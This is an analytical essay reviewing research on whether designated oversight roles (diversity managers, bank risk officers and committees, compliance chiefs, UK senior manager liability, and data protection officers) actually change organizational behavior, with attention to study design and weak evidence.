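Dobbin and Kalev interviewed managers at 89 firms in and around Atlanta, Boston, Chicago and San Francisco to find out why these structures might work. Diversity managers mostly described checking other people's decisions. One at a Boston-area electronics firm asked hiring managers to explain why they chose one candidate over another. A line manager at a food company said that having to explain why you had hired none of six women for delivery jobs "keeps you fairly honest".

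People who expect someone to question a decision make it more carefully, and laboratory experiments have found less bias in simulated hiring under these conditions. Diversity managers also followed up on new recruitment programs, which busy line managers might otherwise have ignored. Committee members came from several departments and could put the committee's ideas into practice there.

Diversity managers have a reason to describe their own work as useful, so the interviews are weak evidence that it was. The interviews do show that the job involved more than producing an annual report. By 2000 most firms had split the work between two offices, with compliance offices increasingly writing the reports and diversity offices running the programs.

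Having someone responsible also seems to have improved the other programs. Kalev and colleagues found that training, ratings, networking and mentoring each worked significantly better for one group in workplaces that also had a responsibility structure. In workplaces without such a structure, mentoring had no detectable effect on Black women's odds, but it raised them by about 35% in workplaces with one. Networking was still followed by lower odds for Black men, but the estimated drop shrank from 16% to 5%.

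These four results come from twelve comparisons (four programs and three groups), and chance alone would probably have produced fewer than one such result. But they are mostly evidence about affirmative action plans, because workplaces had such a plan in 42% of the years studied. They had diversity staff in only about 5% of those years, and a committee in about 5%.

### Diversity training

Diversity training tries to reduce managers' bias by making them aware of it. Most workplaces that trained their managers made attendance mandatory and covered discrimination law. On average, training had no effect for white women, but it lowered their odds by about 9% at employers without federal contracts and raised them by about 11% at contractors. Kalev and colleagues think contractors took it more seriously because regulators were watching and someone in the firm was responsible for compliance.

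The content of training may matter too. Kalev and Dobbin (2024), in *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias*, analyzed more than 800 firms with data up to 2015. After firms introduced training that stressed the law and how to avoid lawsuits, Black women's share of management fell by 14% and white women's by 12%. After firms introduced courses on working with people from different backgrounds, Black men's share of management rose by 10% and Hispanic men's by 14%. About three quarters of the firms that trained managers used the legalistic kind.

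Managers may dislike being told what to think, or may conclude from the course that the firm has dealt with the problem. But firms that invite managers to a voluntary workshop probably differ in other ways, some of them hard to measure, from firms that make them pass a legal exam. Experiments avoid this difficulty, but they give little reason for optimism. The essay cites a 2019 analysis of 492 studies in which interventions slightly reduced unconscious bias in the short term but didn't reduce discriminatory behavior.

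### Federal reviews and lawsuits

Federal officials also checked contractors through compliance reviews, in which they examined a contractor's employment practices and annual affirmative action plan and asked for changes where they found problems. They could seek back pay for workers or bar the company from future contracts. President Trump revoked the executive order behind these reviews in January 2025.

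Because the rules covered only contractors, researchers had something close to a natural experiment. Jonathan Leonard found that between 1974 and 1980 Black men's share of jobs rose from 5.8% to 6.7% at contractors and from 5.3% to 5.9% at other companies, so the increase was 0.3 percentage points larger at contractors. But companies choose whether to seek federal contracts, so the trends might have differed even without the rules. The contractors' advantage disappeared in the early 1980s.

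Kalev and Dobbin looked at the reviews themselves, using 814 workplaces from the same survey. About a third had gone through a review and two thirds had faced a discrimination lawsuit. The effect of a first review depended heavily on when it took place. These are the estimated changes in the odds of a manager belonging to each group:

| First review | Group | Effect in 1971–80 | Effect in 1981–92 | Effect in 1993–2002 |
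|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–80 | White women | +29% | +33% | +37% |
| 1971–80 | Black women | none | +19% | +30% |
| 1971–80 | Black men | +25% | +26% | +24% |
| 1981–92 | White women | – | +13% | none |
| 1981–92 | Black women | – | none | none |
| 1981–92 | Black men | – | +6% | none |
| 1993–2002 | All three groups | – | – | none |

In a typical workplace where white women held 15% of management jobs, a first review would have raised their share to about 19% in the 1970s, but only to 16% in the 1980s.

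The Reagan administration carried out more reviews with half the staff, so each was quicker and less intrusive. The government barred 13 contractors in fiscal years 1977 to 1980 but only four in the next five years. The number of people who received back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986. The increase in reviews was therefore a misleading measure of how well the program was working.

Each additional lawsuit raised the odds for all three groups by roughly 2%, and the change of administration made little difference. First lawsuits had no lasting benefit comparable to that of the early reviews. Where the first suit came in the 1980s, the odds for Black managers were lower in the following decade, by about 7% for women and 11% for men.

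Kalev and Dobbin conclude that a thorough review changes an employer's routines for hiring and promotion, and that the new routines remain after the pressure ends. A lawsuit makes discrimination more expensive for a while, but managers may treat the case as an isolated problem. This explanation is plausible, but the early reviews were both more thorough and more likely to end in punishment, so the study can't fully separate the effect of thoroughness from the effect of punishment.

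The evidence for the long-lasting effect also comes from few workplaces. Only about 4.5% of the yearly observations come after a first review in the 1970s, which probably means a few dozen workplaces. In addition, 18% of the managers who reported a review couldn't say when the first one took place, so the researchers estimated the date. Leaving out the estimated dates didn't change the main results.

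### Limits of the evidence

Nobody assigned these programs or reviews at random, and a new chief executive might appoint a diversity manager and start promoting more women in the same year. Kalev and colleagues checked whether the makeup of management had already begun to change two or three years before adoption, and mostly found that it hadn't. Their results were similar when they compared only workplaces that adopted a program at some point. These checks make selection a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out the effect of a change of leadership that coincided with the program.

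The makeup of management is only an indirect measure of discrimination, because it also depends on who applies, who leaves and how many jobs open up. An employer can improve its figures by hiring Black managers away from a competitor, which leaves the total number of Black managers unchanged. The federal data also put nearly every job above first-line supervisor in one category, so they can't show whether anyone reached the top jobs or received equal pay.

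Some of the gain could come from staffing the diversity office. The average workplace in the study had perhaps 90 managers, so a rise in Black men's share from 2.1% to 2.4% is about a quarter of one manager per workplace. If one in four workplaces gave the new diversity job to a Black man and counted it as management, that alone would produce the increase. This can't explain the results for committees, which usually added no new jobs, or the larger gain for white women.

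### How symbolic structures can still have effects

Edelman's account and these results conflict less than they seem to. The theory of symbolic compliance is strongest for policies, training and grievance procedures, which an employer can adopt without anyone questioning a manager's decision. Training and grievance procedures also have poor estimated effects, while the better results are for staff and committees that can question those decisions. Edelman similarly found, in a 1999 study with Stephen Petterson, that equal-opportunity departments didn't increase diversity directly but expanded recruitment programs, which did.

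The two bodies of work also address different questions. Kalev and Dobbin estimate whether a structure helps on average, while a judge has to decide whether a particular employer discriminated. Suppose 30% of employers without an equal-opportunity office discriminate in promotions, and having an office reduces this to 25%. The office is worth having, but a judge who treats it as proof of fairness will be wrong about one in four employers that have one.

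An employer's motives also don't determine whether a program works. A company may appoint a diversity manager purely to impress a court, and that person may still take the job seriously. A company that sincerely wants more Black managers may buy a training course that makes things worse. In later work, Dobbin and Kalev argued that employers couldn't have chosen ineffective programs on purpose, because they didn't know which ones worked.

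In *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, the legal scholar Plitmann thinks both sides are too generous to the law. Courts have defined diversity as a mix of backgrounds and experiences rather than as a remedy for past exclusion, so Plitmann thinks even a sincere diversity program can't bring about racial equality. The national figures are consistent with this pessimism. According to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Getting to Diversity*, a Black man working in corporate America had a 6% chance of being a manager in both 1985 and 2018. But the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that few workplaces had diversity staff or committees. By 2002, only 11% of the workplaces in the 2006 study had full-time diversity staff and 19% had a committee.

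## Risk and compliance officers in finance

Most employers that appointed diversity staff did so voluntarily, so their results can't show what happens when a rule forces a similar appointment on an organization that doesn't want it. US banking offers a more direct test. After the 2008 financial crisis, federal rules required large banks to have a chief risk officer, who monitors how much the bank could lose, and a committee of directors to oversee that work. Researchers compared the many banks that already had both with those that had to create them.

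### The Dodd-Frank duties

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 to make the financial system more stable. It required every publicly traded bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on its board. The committee had to be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent director as its chair, and meet at least quarterly. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to have experience in it.

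The officer requirement comes from a rule by the Federal Reserve, which supervises these companies, rather than from the Act itself. The Fed made the rule final in March 2014, and it applies to those with at least $50 billion in assets. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* describes the officer's job as setting policies for risk oversight, checking that managers stay within the bank's risk limits, and managing its exposures and controls. The officer reports directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, so bad news can reach the board without going through the chief executive.

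Companies above $50 billion had to comply by January 2015, and smaller ones by July 2015. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

### Finding the banks that had to change

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Most banks above the thresholds already had what the rules required, so the study counts only those that didn't as "treated". Of the 52 banks that were above $10 billion both when the Act passed and in 2014, 38 already had a risk committee, which leaves 14 treated banks. Of the 23 banks above $50 billion, 19 already had a risk officer, which leaves only four.

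The researchers also excluded data from the years between the Act and when each treated bank complied. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, they used data up to 2010 and from 2013 onward.

The comparison group is the large banks that already had a committee or an officer. Like the treated banks, they had to follow the rest of Dodd-Frank, which included stress tests and limits on speculative trading. If those rules affected both groups equally, the comparison cancels out their effect.

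The study uses two main measures of risk. Aggregate risk is the standard deviation of a bank's daily stock returns over a year, or roughly how far the stock moves on a typical day. Tail risk is the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year. Unlike counts of violations, these measures don't rise just because detection improves. But they reflect what investors think of a bank, and Congress was more worried about banks collapsing than about swings in their stock prices.

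### Risk before and after the law

These are the average levels of aggregate risk in each group:

| Duty | Banks | Before the law | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 38 that already had one | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 |
| Committee | 14 that had to create one | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 |
| Officer | 19 that already had one | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 |
| Officer | 4 that had to appoint one | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 |

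Risk fell in every group, but it fell less at the banks that had to change. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore an increase in risk of 0.4 points for the committee requirement and 0.3 points for the officer requirement, but neither is statistically significant.

Adjusting for each bank's size, profitability, capital and other characteristics brought the committee's estimated effect close to zero. Requiring an officer was estimated to increase risk by 0.4 points, a statistically significant increase equal to 23% of the median bank's risk. The results for tail risk followed the same pattern.

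That result is weak for two reasons. It rests on four banks, and standard significance tests tend to overstate significance when so few organizations are treated. More seriously, risk in the two groups wasn't moving in parallel before the law, because during the financial crisis in 2008 and 2009 it rose much more at the banks that already had officers and committees. Their risk then had further to fall, which makes the treated banks look worse by comparison. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out those two years, the officer's estimated effect on aggregate risk became slightly negative and was no longer significant.

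The crisis also accounts for most of the general fall in risk after the law passed, and markets would have calmed somewhat whatever Congress did. For banks in the committee analysis, the adjusted fall was about 1.1 points with the crisis years included but only 0.2 points without them.

Banks that had to create a proper committee did better on one measure, a commercial estimate of each bank's chance of defaulting within a year. The estimate fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at these banks than at the others, which is a large drop given that the median was about 0.4%. The researchers write in their conclusion that this result disappears without the crisis years, but their table still shows a drop of similar size. The result does disappear in their other research design, and a study that tries several measures can easily find one good result by chance.

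### The test at the threshold

In the other design, a regression discontinuity at $10 billion, Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared treated banks just above the threshold with banks below it that had no committee, using only data from the years after the law. They found no significant difference in risk.

This test is less precise than it sounds because "just above" and "just below" cover banks with anywhere from $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, and the main comparisons had only 69 to 75 yearly observations. The published figures don't rule out a cut of a third in a typical bank's risk. The researchers couldn't run the test for the officer requirement because only three banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

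The difference-in-differences estimates for the committee are more precise. The published figures are consistent with aggregate risk falling or rising by up to about a fifth. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a modest and worthwhile one is possible.

### What changed in the journal version

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), the team's revised study, extends the data to 2018 and adds bad loans as a fifth measure of risk. In their own summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers report results from 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%.

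Chance alone would produce about as many favorable results as the team found. The team found more unfavorable results than chance would produce in 120 independent tests, but these tests aren't independent. They reuse the same few banks, so one unusual bank could affect many of them. The 2019 paper reported weak evidence that the officer raised risk, while the 2024 article reports no evidence that either the officer or the committee affected it. The later conclusion is safer. The longer period doesn't fix the shortage of banks, and the team still couldn't run the threshold test for the officer.

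### Why the duties may have had no effect

The simplest explanation is that banks treated the rules as a nuisance and appointed people who had no power or weren't good enough to catch serious problems. Balasubramanyan and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that banks could have done this under close federal supervision.

Banks did write much more about risk. The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. This is almost purely a measure of activity. The increase wasn't significantly different at banks that had to create a committee or appoint an officer, so these duties probably didn't cause even the extra writing.

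Another possible explanation is that the banks with the most to gain had already acted. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) raises this possibility in a summary of the research. If so, the mandate could add little.

Officers may also have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more. Banks make money by taking risks, and a bank that understands its risks better may decide that it has been too timid. Average risk could then stay the same even if every officer was doing useful work, though this would still disappoint legislators who wanted less risk.

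The years after 2010 were fairly calm for US banks. Risk officers are supposed to be most useful in a crisis, so a study of those years could miss most of their benefit.

Dodd-Frank as a whole may still have had an effect. In *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz studied 91 bank holding companies around the time of a 2018 law that loosened several Dodd-Frank rules. At the large banks that benefited, risk and profits rose and compliance costs fell. The law changed too many rules at once for us to tell which of them had been holding risk down.

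### When risk officers went with more risk

Many banks appointed chief risk officers well before Dodd-Frank, under pressure from investors and from laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) followed the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010 to see how they used derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or a currency.

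Banks with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the newer and riskier derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps and options, but not more futures and forwards, which are older and better understood. Pernell and colleagues propose two explanations.

Risk managers gained influence during the banking troubles of the 1980s but lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about disaster. Pernell told the University of Toronto that risk managers responded by rebranding themselves as people who could increase profits. They now aimed to maximize "risk-adjusted returns", meaning the profit a bank earns relative to the risk it takes.

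Suppose a bank is willing to lose up to $100 million in a bad quarter, and its current positions would lose $60 million. A cautious officer sees the $40 million difference as a useful cushion, while one who wants to maximize risk-adjusted returns sees it as unused capacity and may recommend derivatives to use it. According to a Newswise release about the study, risk officers came to think that such margins for error didn't serve shareholders.

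The other explanation is "organizational licensing". Psychologists call people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if they had earned it, "moral licensing". Pernell and colleagues apply the idea to organizations. When a bank appoints a chief risk officer, its trading-desk managers may conclude that someone else is now handling risk and stop policing themselves.

Both explanations are plausible, but data on derivatives holdings can't easily separate them because either one would lead to more risky derivatives after the appointment. The distinction matters because changing the officer's mandate might fix the first problem but wouldn't necessarily fix the second.

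Some banks may also have appointed an officer because they already planned to expand into complicated derivatives and needed an expert in them. The banks in this study chose whether and when to appoint an officer, so selection is a bigger problem here than in the Dodd-Frank research. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant increase in derivatives trading at banks that had to appoint an officer, but with only four such banks, they could easily have missed an increase.

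Pernell notes that many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives. Canadian officers may have had different goals, or chief executives and investors may have kept the officers in check.

### Presence and power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked how strong a bank's risk function was rather than whether it had one. They studied the 74 largest publicly listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, and scored each one every year from 1999 to 2007 on five points:

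- whether the chief risk officer was an executive officer of the company;
- whether the officer was among its five highest-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any outside director on the risk committee had banking experience;
- whether the committee met more often than average.

They combined the five features into an index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives most weight to features that tend to occur together. They left out whether a bank had a risk officer at all, partly because banks didn't have to report it.

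Banks that scored higher on the index in 2006 had less exposure to risky mortgage-backed securities, traded fewer derivatives and had fewer bad loans during the crisis in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period, an increase of one standard deviation in a bank's score was followed by a large drop, of about 0.6 standard deviations, in both its aggregate risk and its tail risk.

These banks strengthened their risk functions voluntarily, so it is uncertain whether doing so reduced their risk. Ellul and Yerramilli note that banks facing more danger may build stronger controls, which would hide some of the benefit. A cautious bank may also both take less risk and give its risk officer more authority, which would exaggerate the benefit. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and used another method to account for the effect of past risk on current controls. As with diversity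 staff, a change of leadership could still explain both the stronger controls and the lower risk.

These results may differ from the Dodd-Frank results largely because of what the researchers counted. In the 2019 study, a bank had a chief risk officer if an executive's title contained the word "risk". The researchers couldn't tell from public filings whether that person had the right experience or really reported to both the chief executive and the committee, so a bank that ignored its risk officer counted the same as one that respected the officer and let them stop a trade. The researchers could check whether the committee was separate, had an independent chair and met quarterly, but not whether its members understood risk.

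Ellul and Yerramilli give an example of a company that had a risk manager but ignored him. David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to warn senior managers about subprime loans before the crisis but couldn't restrain them.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. One found that bank stocks did better in 2007 and 2008 if the risk officer reported to the board, but that having a risk committee made no difference. The other, a 2015 study of financial institutions that voluntarily formed risk committees, concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

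It is easier to require firms to have a risk officer than to require that the officer have power. High pay probably indicates that a chief executive listens to the risk officer, but a rule that put every risk officer among the five best-paid executives wouldn't make anyone listen. It might make matters worse if the pay included a bonus tied to profits. A rule about who can remove the officer seems more promising. Banking Dive reports that James Lam, as chair of the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, sought a written rule that the chief executive couldn't hire or fire the risk officer, or change their pay, without the committee's approval. A regulator could check that quite easily.

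Giving risk officers more power isn't enough either. By Pernell's account, the banks that took on the most risky derivatives had promoted their risk experts to executive positions and given them much more power. This is hard to reconcile with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with stronger risk functions traded fewer derivatives in the crisis, since the studies cover overlapping years and many of the same banks. The findings may differ partly because banks also score higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index if they have an active and experienced board committee, which could keep a profit-minded officer in check. Neither study tests this explanation.

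Individual failures show the limits of the rule, though they don't settle the question. JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of the previous year, even though the rule required one. Lam thought the bank lacked a strong and independent officer, which filling the vacancy would not necessarily have provided.

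### Compliance chiefs at investment advisers

Since 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required the investment advisers it registers, which are firms that manage money for clients, to adopt written compliance policies, review them at least once a year and name a chief compliance officer. Many of these firms are tiny. The compliance officer can have other jobs, and at a small firm is often the owner.

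Bernard Madoff's firm, which ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, registered as an adviser in 2006. His brother Peter was its compliance chief. According to the SEC, Peter wrote compliance manuals and reports of annual reviews, but the firm never put the policies into practice and nobody carried out the reviews. He pleaded guilty in 2012 to charges that included falsifying records and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

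Invention of this kind is presumably rare, but SEC examiners have found many weak compliance programs. In a 2020 alert, they described compliance chiefs who had too many other duties to do the job, or who couldn't get information from senior managers. Some advisers couldn't show that they had done an annual review. These are examples from inspections, so we can't tell from them how common the problems were.

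There seems to be no good estimate of the rule's effect on misconduct. It applied to every SEC-registered adviser at about the same time. Most advisers managing less than $25 million registered with state regulators instead, but comparing firms just above and below that threshold would not separate the rule's effect from the effects of other differences between SEC and state regulation.

Two natural experiments show that SEC oversight as a whole matters. In a 2019 article, Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar found that after Dodd-Frank moved mid-sized advisers from the SEC to state regulators, client complaints against them rose by 30 to 40% of the usual rate, relative to advisers that stayed with the SEC. Stephen Dimmock and William Gerken used changes in which hedge funds had to register, and found that funds misreported their returns less when under SEC oversight.

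Advisers that left the SEC's supervision were no longer subject to the compliance rule or SEC inspections, so the loss of either could explain the rise in complaints. But the rise was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources, which suggests that much of the benefit came from outside checks on the firm. Some of the better evidence on preventing misconduct by individual advisers concerns training rather than compliance chiefs. It comes from a study of the ethics questions in advisers' licensing exams.

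### Personal liability in the UK

An officer may work harder, or find it easier to say no to a colleague, if a failure could end the officer's own career. In 2013, a UK parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had largely escaped responsibility for the financial crisis because nobody could show which of them had been in charge of what went wrong. The UK has since built this career risk into its rules through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 for banks and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

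Under this regime, a regulator must approve each senior manager, including the heads of risk and compliance at larger firms, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but it must prove that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped the plan before it took effect. Firms must also certify every year that other staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

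Under the UK rules, unlike the Dodd-Frank approach, a bank can't comply by giving one person the title of risk officer, because the head of trading remains personally responsible for trading. That should make organizational licensing less likely, since other managers can't assume that risk is someone else's responsibility.

Penalties have been rare. In the best-known early case, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000. Abarca hadn't made sure that a supplier was ready for a computer migration, which went badly wrong and locked many customers out of their accounts. The small number of fines isn't evidence that managers now take more care.

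The official evaluations are favorable, but they mostly report opinions. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, nearly all the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on behavior. Firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator otherwise. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices conduct, found that banks had made a real effort to apply the rules, but that many couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

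A better test should be possible because the regime applied to banks from 2016, insurers from 2018 and most other firms from 2019. A researcher could compare changes in misconduct across the three groups. But the dates were public years in advance, and many firms probably prepared early, which would make the regime's effect harder to detect.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed changes meant to halve the regime's administrative burden. The changes would require advance approval for fewer senior managers and remove the annual certification of staff from legislation, so that regulators could replace it with simpler rules. Managers would remain personally responsible for their own areas.

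## Privacy officers in Europe and the United States

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives data protection officers the sort of job protection that James Lam sought for a bank's risk officer. An organization can't dismiss or penalize its data protection officer for doing the job, or instruct the officer on how to do it. Officers need this protection because they look after people whose interests often conflict with the organization's. For example, a shop might want to keep every customer's purchase history forever, and its officer has to explain why it can't.

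### Who needs an officer in Europe

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. An organization must appoint a data protection officer if:

- it is a public authority or body, other than a court acting as a court;
- its main activities require it to monitor people regularly and systematically on a large scale; or
- its main activities involve large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions.

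A hospital or an online advertising network therefore needs an officer, while a bakery that only keeps its own payroll doesn't. By 2023 more than 700,000 organizations had registered an officer, according to research cited in the *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators.

The officer advises the organization on its duties, monitors whether it complies, and is the regulator's point of contact. Before a risky new use of data, the organization must write an impact assessment of the possible harm to people and ask the officer's advice. It must also involve the officer early in every issue that concerns personal data, give them enough resources, and have them report directly to top management. But managers can reject the officer's advice, and the organization remains responsible for any violation.

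An officer can work part-time, serve several organizations or be an outside contractor, as long as any other duties don't conflict with the role. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a conflict may exist if the officer also helps decide why and how the organization processes personal data, so a head of marketing would be a poor choice. A company that breaks the rules on officers can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

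The role comes from Germany, where a 1977 law required companies to appoint a privacy officer if at least five employees regularly worked on the automated processing of personal data. The officer reported directly to management and took no instructions on privacy matters. In 1995 an EU directive let other countries excuse companies from notifying the regulator about their data processing if they appointed such an officer. Many countries still did not require one before the GDPR. Germany still protects its officers more strongly than EU law does, since an employer that must have an officer can dismiss that person only for a serious reason. The Court of Justice accepted this stricter rule in 2022, provided it doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims.

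### Privacy officials in US health care

The United States has no general law like the GDPR, but health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) also require a responsible person. Most organizations covered by the rules had to follow them from April 2003. Health insurers and nearly all hospitals, doctors and pharmacies must name a privacy official to develop and carry out their privacy policies. They must also train their staff and name a contact for complaints. A related rule requires them to have a security official and to evaluate their safeguards periodically.

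HIPAA has no rule about whom the privacy official reports to, no special protection against dismissal and no ban on conflicting duties. At a small dental practice, the official may be the dentist. A HIPAA official runs the privacy program, while a European officer mostly checks and advises on other people's work. Running the program probably gives the official more influence over daily practice, but it also means that the person who reviews a policy is often its author.

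### How independent European officers are

In 2023, 25 European regulators examined whether organizations treated their privacy officers as the law requires. Most used a common questionnaire. Together they contacted 42,875 organizations and 19,087 officers, and received complete replies from 15,108 organizations (about 35%) and 2,382 officers (about 12%). Organizations that neglect their officer were presumably less likely to answer a regulator's questions about it.

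Four regulators surveyed only the private sector, and on average 91% of their respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient. The average was 66% for the six that surveyed public bodies, which suggests that about a third of public-sector officers may lack resources. These averages are rough because the EDPB did not weight them by number of replies. Austria's regulator contacted only eleven banks, yet its result makes up a quarter of the private-sector average. Belgium's regulator wrote to all registered officers and got much worse results, with 61% of public-sector respondents and 33% of private-sector respondents saying that resources were insufficient.

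The EDPB reports that up to 15 regulators found likely conflicts of interest or other risks to officers' independence, but it gives no overall share of officers with a conflict. On average, about a fifth of respondents said that their officer took part in decisions about processing data, and more than a third said that the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments. In seven countries, more than 20% said that the officer was in top management. In a typical country, about 14% said that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids.

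Access to top management looks somewhat better. On average, 16.9% of respondents said nobody expected the officer to report to the highest level, and another 2.9% said the officer should report but didn't. The most common answer, at 44.5%, was one or two reports a year. An officer who files no regular report might still be able to call the chief executive, so these figures don't directly measure access. But some organizations clearly haven't followed the law, since a few regulators found officers who were expected to report to lower levels of management. Even a large company may interpret the duty loosely. According to an article by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Uber's officer reported to the chief legal officer and the chief privacy officer.

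Respondents' answers also seem to depend on who they are. These are the average shares in the surveys of organizations and of officers:

| Answer | Organizations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's tasks are clearly defined in writing | 86% | 71% |
| The officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organization follows the officer's opinions very well | 61% | 47% |
| The officer is always consulted on data protection issues | 28% | 21% |

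Organizations gave more flattering answers than officers every time. Part of the gap may reflect differences between countries, because most regulators surveyed either organizations or officers, not both. But the EDPB warns that organizations may have made their compliance look better than their officers would have. It also notes that answers were generally more positive in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys.

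A survey can reveal little about lawbreaking. Only 12 of the 15,108 organizations surveyed admitted failing to appoint an officer when the law required one. But when Ireland's regulator assessed public bodies in 2020, it found 77 that might not be complying with the rules on officers.

Even perfectly honest answers would describe only the officer's position, not whether the organization misused data.

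### The French survey of benefits

France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, has tried to show that officers are worth having. Its *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) uses a survey of data protection officers (DPOs) that a vocational training association carried out for the labor ministry in January 2024. The survey had 3,625 respondents, and the CNIL also interviewed ten officers whom the French officers' association had suggested.

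The CNIL concludes that the role is often profitable because it can help a company win contracts, avoid fines, prevent data breaches and manage data more efficiently. Of the officers surveyed, 42% said that having an officer helped their company win tenders, compared with 50% of those whom the company regularly consulted. One interviewee said that compliance work had saved €400,000 in server costs, presumably because the company kept less data. Another reported that after training on fraudulent emails, the share of staff who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21% to 5%.

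These answers are weak evidence that officers change conduct. The respondents were judging the value of their own jobs and could only guess how many breaches they had prevented. The survey also covered only officers, so the CNIL could not compare companies that had an officer with companies that did not.

Selection is a problem even within the survey. The CNIL found that officers reported more benefits in larger companies and in those that saw compliance as an opportunity. It also found that companies committed to compliance gave their officers more resources. The CNIL calls this a return on investment, but the pattern may only mean that careful companies fund their officers well.

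Winning a tender also doesn't show that a company protects personal data. If buyers only check whether a bidder has an officer, a company could win with a cosmetic appointment. The fall in clicks on suspicious links is closer to an outcome measure, but it comes from one company and is evidence about the training rather than the duty to have an officer.

### What privacy officers and engineers told researchers

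Interviews can reveal more than a questionnaire about how an officer influences daily decisions. In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven US companies and found that few paid any attention to privacy. Some had no privacy policy, and others ignored theirs.

About fifteen years later, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found a very different situation. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whose peers had named them as industry leaders. Most US companies have no legal duty to appoint a chief privacy officer, but many had done so by then, often at a senior level.

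These officers treated the law as a minimum. US privacy law at the time mostly required companies to disclose what they did with customers' data and perhaps offer customers a choice. The officers instead asked what customers would expect, and described their main task as keeping customers' trust. The most successful officers had influence with the chief executive and reported directly to the board. They also shared responsibility with managers in each business unit, and some companies placed privacy staff in those units who could spot problems while a product was still in development.

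The officers credited outside pressure for much of their influence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, had begun to use that power on privacy in the late 1990s. States had passed laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and journalists and campaigners were paying attention. Some of the officers owed their jobs to an FTC case against their employer. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that the law also helped by being vague, because this left officers room to use their judgment. This is plausible, since an expert is more useful than a checklist when a company doesn't know what the FTC will object to next.

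Their later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), added four European countries. Officers in Germany resembled the American ones, while the more rule-bound companies in France and Spain tended toward compliance processes that affected their work less. Germany had required an officer for decades, so a legal duty doesn't necessarily turn the job into paperwork. But these countries differ in many other ways, and we can't tell from so few what the duty itself contributed.

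The legal scholar Ari Waldman asked whether the officers' ideas reached the people who build products. *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) draws on interviews in 2016 and 2017 with nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers, and with 14 lawyers at outside firms. The published findings focus on interviewees who had worked at technology companies, from Google and Facebook to start-ups.

Most of the engineers who had a definition of privacy thought it meant giving users notice or keeping hackers out. Few of the engineers remembered meeting a lawyer or privacy specialist to discuss their own work. At many of their companies, the checkpoints and impact assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan's officers had described either didn't exist or went unused. Privacy had become a formality. New employees often dealt with privacy staff only in their first days, and engineers with no privacy training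 made decisions as problems came up.

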